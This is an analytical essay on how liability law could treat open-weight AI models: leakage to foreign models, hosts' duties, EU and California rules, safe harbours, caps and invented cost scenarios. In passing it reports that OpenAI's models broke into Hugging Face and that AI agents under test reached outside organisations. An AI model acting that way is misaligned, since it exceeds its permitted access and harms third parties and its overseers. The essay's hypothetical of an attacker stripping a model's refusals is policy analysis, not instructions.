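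Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation. The tests would matter most to open-weight developers, because they could not release a model that failed by promising to monitor its users. Amodei wrote that the results should be used to determine whether open models pose extra risk and whether developers can reduce it.

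Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei rejected accusations of trying to shield his closed-model business from competition. Masnick argued that Anthropic would forbid the methods that make open models good, and that distillation is a form of learning, no more theft than training on copyrighted books. The law firm Mishcon de Reya likewise found the complaint about distillation hard to accept from an industry facing lawsuits over pirated books. It added that the month's most instructive incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, did not involve open weights.

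These criticisms are strongest on distillation, where Anthropic's safety argument also serves its commercial interest. They do not rebut the point about biology. The Hugging Face incident shows that closed models can cause harm, but OpenAI could shut its models down afterwards.

### If American releases fell and Chinese ones continued

Leakage occurs when an activity moves beyond a rule's reach, so the harm continues even though the jurisdiction's own companies are no longer involved. In the invented example, publishing the large firm's model creates $25 million in expected harm. If four-fifths of that harm would happen anyway because attackers would switch to a Chinese model, withholding the American model would avoid only $5 million. If no foreign model were close in capability, withholding it would avoid the full $25 million.

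Honest users can also switch to Chinese models. If publication was worth $40 million to them and they could get three-quarters of that value by switching, withholding would cost them $10 million, twice the public's gain in safety under these assumptions.

Many models already have good substitutes. Raschka reports in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that Glimmer ranks slightly behind Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, a model of similar size, on an independent index. If liability had stopped Meta from publishing Glimmer, an attacker would have lost almost nothing. This reasoning would not apply to a model well ahead of K3. Even then, Commey's analysis suggests that withholding the weights would delay skilled attackers more than stop them.

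Attackers can switch to Chinese models more freely than many honest users because they aren't bound by procurement rules. TechCentral.ie reported in October 2026, for example, that US federal agencies could no longer use DeepSeek's models. Honest users who did switch might also be less safe. The Manhattan Institute cites government tests in which Chinese models were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than American ones. That is a risk for a clinic whose software reads emails from strangers, but it matters little to an attacker who would remove the safeguards anyway.

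Opponents of regulation also object on strategic grounds. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), written for Andreessen Horowitz, argues that the models developers build on will become the infrastructure of the world's AI systems. Zuckerberg warned that even a one-month delay could add "significant risk to American leadership", according to Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*. The article also notes that flexible rules for open models would help Meta against OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg probably exaggerated the risk of a month's delay, since Meta itself took 66 days to publish an open version of Muse Spark after promising one.

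Leakage arguments also tend to rely on foreign models improving at the same rate whatever American companies do. Wang expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open, so publishing it may help them build their next models. If American companies published less, Chinese open models might progress somewhat more slowly, in which case withholding models would avoid more harm than a comparison of today's models suggests.

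Nobody has established how much distilling closed American models helps foreign developers. After officials claimed that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign companies whose models copied American ones. Masnick reports that several people he consulted did not see how Moonshot could have distilled Fable 5, because it had been available so briefly. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, the closed models that American companies sell access to may contribute more to foreign open models than the weights they release.

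Amodei accepts the leakage argument for one kind of rule, a ban on American businesses using Chinese models. He wrote that such a ban would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He added that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might agree to it for biological weapons out of self-interest. Anthropic had made a similar argument in June against the export order on its own models, pointing out that other companies' models had much the same abilities. The Next Web compares that objection with the open-weights letter, since in both cases a restriction would take a capability away only from people who follow the rules.

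### Could a rule reach foreign models through American companies?

Supporters of liability can reply that a rule could cover not only developers but also the companies that run open models on their own servers, through which many people use them. The Manhattan Institute lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can offer Chinese models, and American courts can reach all four. A legislature could require these companies to test a foreign model before offering it, or make them pay for harm if they were careless.

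Hosts are also better placed than developers to prevent some misuse, because they can close accounts and see at least some of what customers do. Slater argues that legal duties should reflect an actor's "actual knowledge and control" instead of requiring developers to monitor everyone downstream. By that standard, the company running a model should often have more duties than the company that published it. Large models are also hard to run at home, which pushes people towards hosts. Meta's recommended home setup for Muse Spark Open is two high-end Mac Studios with a terabyte of memory between them.

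Sites that distribute weights could have duties too. Hugging Face's block on Llama 3.2 shows that a site can block downloads in particular territories when a developer asks, and a government could require the same for a dangerous foreign model. But Tencent also distributes its models through two Chinese sites, GitCode and ModelScope, which would be much harder for an American court to reach. Someone who downloaded a model there could run it on rented chips without telling the cloud company what it was. Requiring sites to block such models would reduce casual misuse and make ordinary businesses safer, but it would probably not have stopped the attacker in the hospital example.

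Liability could also lead hosts to stop offering some models. Competition pushes their prices towards the cost of computing, so they earn little from each model, as DuPont did from implants. A host facing a large claim over one model might drop it and keep offering the other hundred.

When hosts choose which models to drop, they could favour American developers. The AI LEAD Act would usually let the host of an unmodified model out of a lawsuit if an American court could make the developer pay, so hosts would run less risk by offering Meta's model than Moonshot's. This would reduce leakage among American businesses if Meta were still willing to publish a model despite being liable for it.

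## Can a liability rule be written to spare open releases?

Legislators can reduce a liability rule's burden on open releases by exempting small or non-commercial developers, ending a developer's responsibility when someone else alters its model, protecting developers that test and disclose, or capping what a developer owes. Each limit makes publishing weights less risky for some developers, but it also leaves some victims without compensation or gives some developers less reason to take care.

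### Exempting developers by size

A size threshold, such as the revenue test in California's SB 53, spares small developers fixed legal costs, which they are least able to afford. But it does not help a five-person firm if liability leads Meta to stop publishing the models the firm adapts. It also exempts small developers whose models spread widely.

Legislators can also remove a threshold. The California AI Transparency Act requires developers of image, video and audio generators to embed hidden labels in the output. It originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026, deleted that condition, so the Act now covers anyone whose generator is publicly accessible in California (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). A student who publishes a fine-tuned image model may now have the same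 labelling duties as Google.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), allows manufacturers to waive some claims against small software firms, but it does not exempt small companies from victims' claims. For example, a carmaker that builds a start-up's model into a car can agree not to recover from the start-up any damages it pays because the model was defective. An injured driver could still sue the start-up directly.

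### Limiting duties to what a developer controls

Open-source developers have recently persuaded California's legislators to change two laws that assumed a company controls its software after release. Slater describes the first, AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025. It required operating system providers to collect each user's age at account setup and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft could do this, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, a free operating system, and some have no central accounts. The law also seemed to make people who contributed code responsible for the age checks. Developers warned that small projects might have to stop serving users in the affected states.

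Legislators responded with AB 1856, which limits the duties to complete consumer products, not components, and exempts anyone who distributes software under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 69 to 0, according to CyberInsider (2026). Colorado's legislators took a similar approach. EFF considered AB 1856's exemption an improvement but opposed the rest of the bill, which would extend age collection to browsers and websites.

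Slater concludes that such solutions are available but take legal and technical expertise, which many small projects lack. The exemption was also easy to grant because a copy of Linux without an age check does little damage, whereas exempting a model that can attack hospitals could lead to great harm.

The second dispute concerned open weights more directly. According to a California Assembly analysis, the original AI Transparency Act required a developer to revoke a licence if it knew the licensee had removed the system's labelling capability. In June 2026 the code host GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable. They proposed that developers should only have to tell users about good practice in their documentation, as under a European code.

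SB 1000 gave them much of what they wanted. The enacted text (CalMatters, 2026) lets a developer choose between ending the licence and notifying the licensee, within 72 hours of discovering the change. A notified licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If it does neither, the developer must tell the Attorney General. The developer has no duty to "monitor, investigate, or otherwise inquire into" what licensees do.

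The Software Freedom Conservancy (2026), a charity that supports free software, said the companies had misunderstood open-source licensing. It argued that none of them released a complete generative AI system under an open-source licence, and that even the strictest open-source licences already allow for laws of this kind. Whoever was right about the licences, the final clause removes a duty that an open-weight developer could not have carried out. But a developer can avoid having to act on altered copies by never looking for them. The clause would also do nothing about the hospital's attacker, whom nobody could identify.

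### When somebody else alters the model

Many developers' main fear is being held liable for changes that a stranger made. Under the EU directive, a developer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market, unless the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control. The directive defines control unusually broadly, to include any modification that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to", and open-weight licences authorise people to modify the model. Read literally, the directive could treat a developer as controlling changes that it has no way of seeing.

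SB 1047's final text used the idea of control in the opposite way, ending the shutdown duty for copies the developer no longer controlled. How much a promise to limit liability to what developers control would protect them therefore depends largely on how the law defines control.

A developer could argue that it never consented to the removal of a model's refusals. Under one of the directive's explanatory recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to the connection of another component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. But the recital does not mention modifications, and a licence that permits all changes goes further than failing to prohibit them. A licence that expressly forbade removing safeguards would give the developer a better argument. An attacker would ignore the ban, but it could still help place the alteration outside the developer's control. It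 would help much less under the AI LEAD Act, where a developer loses the defence if it could have anticipated the alteration.

The definition of a substantial modification creates a second difficulty. Where product safety rules set no test of their own, a change to a product's performance or purpose is substantial only if the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it. A developer that had tested harmful fine-tuning would have foreseen it, so someone who removed the model's refusals and sold the result might not count as the manufacturer of a new product. Careful testing could therefore make it harder for the original developer to pass on responsibility.

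Even a developer that can still use the defence for later changes has to show that the model was not defective from the start. If a court decided that the public was entitled to expect safeguards that survive cheap fine-tuning, the directive would not allow the attacker's crime to reduce the developer's liability. Its recitals give the example of a third party who exploits a security weakness. The recitals also help the developer, because they describe foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and fine-tuning a model to attack a hospital is unlawful, even if it is predictable.

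A clearer clause would divide liability according to what each party contributed. Anyone who modified a model would be liable for dangers their changes created, and the developer would be liable for abilities it trained into the model and safeguards it never tested. Courts would still have to separate the two parties' contributions, and victims would bear the modifier's share of the losses whenever nobody could find the modifier.

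### Comparing harm with what was already available

SB 1047 made an exception for information that people could find elsewhere, in an attempt to hold developers responsible only for danger they had added. This addresses developers' fear of paying for an attack that would have happened anyway. To apply the idea to a model's abilities also, legislators would have to decide when to compare the model with what is available elsewhere.

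If courts compared the model with what was available on the day of its release, the developer could estimate its risk before publishing. But it might still have to pay for an attack four years later, when anyone could have used a newer model instead. If courts compared the model with what was available on the day of the attack, the developer's liability would shrink as substitutes appeared, but victims could end up with nobody to sue. If five companies had published equally capable models, for example, each could argue that its own made no difference because the other four were available. A clause could prevent this by requiring courts to compare each model only with what existed before any of the five appeared, though claimants and developers would need experts to reconstruct what attackers could do at that time.

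### Does a company's free release count as commercial?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software when its developer or supplier is not acting commercially. It covers other software, whether people download it or use it through a service. The rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

The recitals describe free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone can use, modify and redistribute. A model under Apache 2.0 comes closer to this description than Muse Spark Open, whose licence has commercial restrictions. On a strict reading, even the Apache model might not qualify if its developer kept the training code and data private. The directive does not mention model weights, so a court would have to decide whether such a model qualifies.

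Under the directive, a company can supply a product commercially "whether in return for payment or free of charge", so a model that is given away can still be a commercial release. According to a recital, products given away in a sponsoring campaign still have a business character. Supplying open-source software is commercial if the supplier charges for it or takes users' personal data for anything other than improving the software's security or compatibility. However, uploading software to an open repository does not in itself put it on the market, and the rules normally do not cover supply by a non-profit.

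Ai2, the Swiss public project and a graduate student would therefore probably be exempt, provided their models count as open source. Mistral and Meta probably would not be, because both run businesses based on their models, and a free download can bring customers to a paid service. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in free models, because it sells chips to people who run them. A company could argue that a particular release was research from which it earned nothing. A court might accept that argument for a small experimental model used in none of the company's products, but the argument would be hard to make for a flagship model.

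The exemption thus reassures volunteers and non-profits, who would be among the first to stop publishing, but does little to keep the largest open models available. It also moves some liability to the firms that use exempt models. If a five-person firm builds Ai2's model into software it sells to patients, the firm, but not Ai2, can be liable for a defect in the model, at least under this directive. The firm might prefer a commercial model whose developer would share the liability.

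Two time limits help every open-weight developer. Models on the EU market before 9 December, such as Mistral Large 4, stay under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software, though a substantially modified version released later can count as a new product. Under the new rules, liability normally ends ten years after a product first reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Most claims over a model would therefore expire even if its weights were still circulating. The AI LEAD Act has no such limit.

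### The AI Liability Directive and the calls to revive it

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so.

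Calls for new legislation grew in 2026 after AI agents being tested at American companies reached outside organisations. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, had pointed to gaps in the law. They worried that individuals and European businesses lacked full protection when large companies' experiments caused harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintained that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

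Companies cannot claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive, and a developer can avoid liability under it by proving that it never placed the product on the market, which may be true of a model still in testing. The AI Act lets the Commission fine developers but does not compensate anyone they harm.

The incidents behind these calls did not involve open weights, but a revived directive would affect open releases. It could help the hospital group seek compensation for its $80 million loss, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover. A developer that had taken proper care would still have a defence, so a fault-based law could raise its legal costs without making it pay for every attack.

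### Protecting developers that test and disclose

A safe harbour protects developers from liability in return for taking precautions. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed one in June 2025 in the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would make a developer immune from civil claims over its model's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, used the model to serve a client.

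To qualify for immunity, the developer would have to publish, before deployment, a model card describing the training data, tests, limitations and safeguards. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including any guiding document used in training, and warn professionals about known failures. Trade secrets could stay private only if they were unrelated to safety. Immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. A developer would also lose immunity if it took more than 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, and the delay caused harm.

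Lummis denied that her bill would give AI "blanket immunity" (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). The bill would help an open-weight developer if a doctor relied on its model to calculate a dose and the model got it wrong. The doctor would remain responsible to the patient, and the developer would avoid repeated lawsuits like those that drove DuPont out of implants. The bill would not help the developer after the attack on the hospital group, because the attacker was not a professional serving a client.

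Fine-tuners might also struggle to qualify. The bill counts anyone who modifies a model as a developer, and it requires documents that a small firm may not have, such as the original company's instructions to its human raters.

Daniel Kokotajlo, of the non-profit AI Futures Project, said his team had advised on the draft and tentatively endorsed it, as VentureBeat (2025) reported. His reservations were that a company could keep its instructions secret by accepting liability, that 30 days might be too long in a crisis, and that companies might redact too much. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* shows the bill still in committee.

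California enacted a weaker incentive on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up state-designated organisations to verify AI systems. Audits are voluntary, and an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability if someone later sues (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register from 2029. OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own standards before national and international ones were ready (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

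An open-weight developer could use such an audit to show that it had taken reasonable care, but it might still lose. The auditors will assess internal controls, and this may suit closed developers better because many of their controls operate after release. A safe harbour designed for open weights would instead have to specify precautions to take before publication, such as filtering the training data and testing what harmful fine-tuning can achieve. If it gave full immunity for passing a fixed set of tests, developers would have little reason to look for dangers that the tests missed.

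### Caps, limits on who can sue, and compensation funds

A liability cap makes the worst case affordable, so it matters most to risk-averse firms and their insurers. The EU's 1985 directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, at no less than 70 million ecu (the forerunner of the euro). The new directive forbids such caps because they would undermine the protection of individuals. It also forbids contracts that limit what an injured person can recover.

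In the earlier invented example, a large firm could earn $10 million by publishing a model, with a 3 percent risk of an attack, or $8 million by keeping it closed, with a 1 percent risk. It kept the model closed because it would owe $250 million after an attack. Any liability cap below $100 million would make publishing more profitable. The small firm, with $20 million in assets, would gain nothing from a $100 million cap because it could never pay that much.

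Legislators can also reduce the number of lawsuits by leaving enforcement to the state. Of California's AI and privacy bills in 2026, only SB 1119, on chatbots used by children, created a new private right to sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). State enforcement protects developers from hundreds of separate claims, but victims must depend on officials to act for them.

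A compensation fund could pay victims when the responsible person is missing, exempt or bankrupt. The EU directive allows member states to use or create such schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenue", but does not require them to. Unlike the American vaccine scheme, these funds would add to victims' rights without restricting claims against manufacturers, so they would help the hospital's patient but not reassure the developer.

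Nuclear law combines several of these devices. The international conventions, which the directive leaves in place for nuclear accidents, make a plant's operator liable regardless of fault, require it to have insurance or other financial security, and allow limits on what it owes. This works partly because each plant has one known operator and an inspector can check the plant's safety every year. An insurer covering published weights would have to price everything that strangers might later do with them.

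### Less care where mistakes are permanent?

Any liability exemption for open releases weakens developers' incentive to be careful where mistakes are hardest to correct. An open-weight developer has to find any danger before it publishes the model, and it has less reason to look for dangers if the law excuses it from paying for the harm that results.

An exemption could even reward a company for giving up control of its model. If courts held closed developers responsible for misuse but excused open ones, a company with a dangerous model could escape liability by publishing its weights.

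One reply is that exemptions need not remove all responsibility. The EU's exemption removes strict product liability but leaves national fault laws in place, so a volunteer who carelessly published a dangerous model could still be sued for negligence. Firms that sell products containing exempt software are also liable for its defects, which gives them a reason to test it. Both arguments work well for ordinary defects, such as a model that miscalculates doses. The second does not apply to the hospital attack, because the attacker got the model directly from its developer, with no other firm involved that could have tested it. The case for an exemption is therefore much stronger for research models with modest abilities than for the most capable models.

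### One altered model under four rules

Suppose the large firm publishes its model free of charge, and a stranger removes the model's refusals and uses it in the $500 million attack. An exemption for non-commercial releases would probably not cover the firm, so its decision whether to publish would depend on the rule's other clauses.

The table applies three of them to the invented figures, starting from strict liability for half the harm. It assumes that every attack with the published model involves an alteration, and that the safe harbour requires $2 million of testing and safeguards, which cut the risk of publishing to 2 percent. The safe harbour is open to both kinds of release.

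| Rule | Firm's expected gain if it publishes | Firm's expected gain if it stays closed | Expected harm from the choice it makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for half the harm | $2.5 million | $5.5 million | $5 million (closed) |
| Whoever alters the model takes over all responsibility | $10 million | $5.5 million | $15 million (published) |
| Safe harbour for testing | $8 million | $6 million | $10 million (published) |
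| Damages capped at $50 million | $8.5 million | $7.5 million | $15 million (published) |

The firm would still release the model openly under any of the three clauses. Passing responsibility to the attacker has the greatest drawbacks. Victims would recover nothing if the police never found the attacker, and the firm would publish even if that brought in only $6 million, less than it could earn from a closed service, because publishing would free it from liability. The cap lets victims recover up to $50 million but gives the firm little reason to spend $2 million on safety, since that would reduce its expected damages by only $500,000.

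The safe harbour reduces the harm by a third compared with the other two clauses, provided that the required precautions work. Victims still go uncompensated. A fund could compensate them only if someone other than the firm supplied most of the money, because the most it could charge the firm for an open release without stopping publication is $2 million, a fifth of the expected harm.
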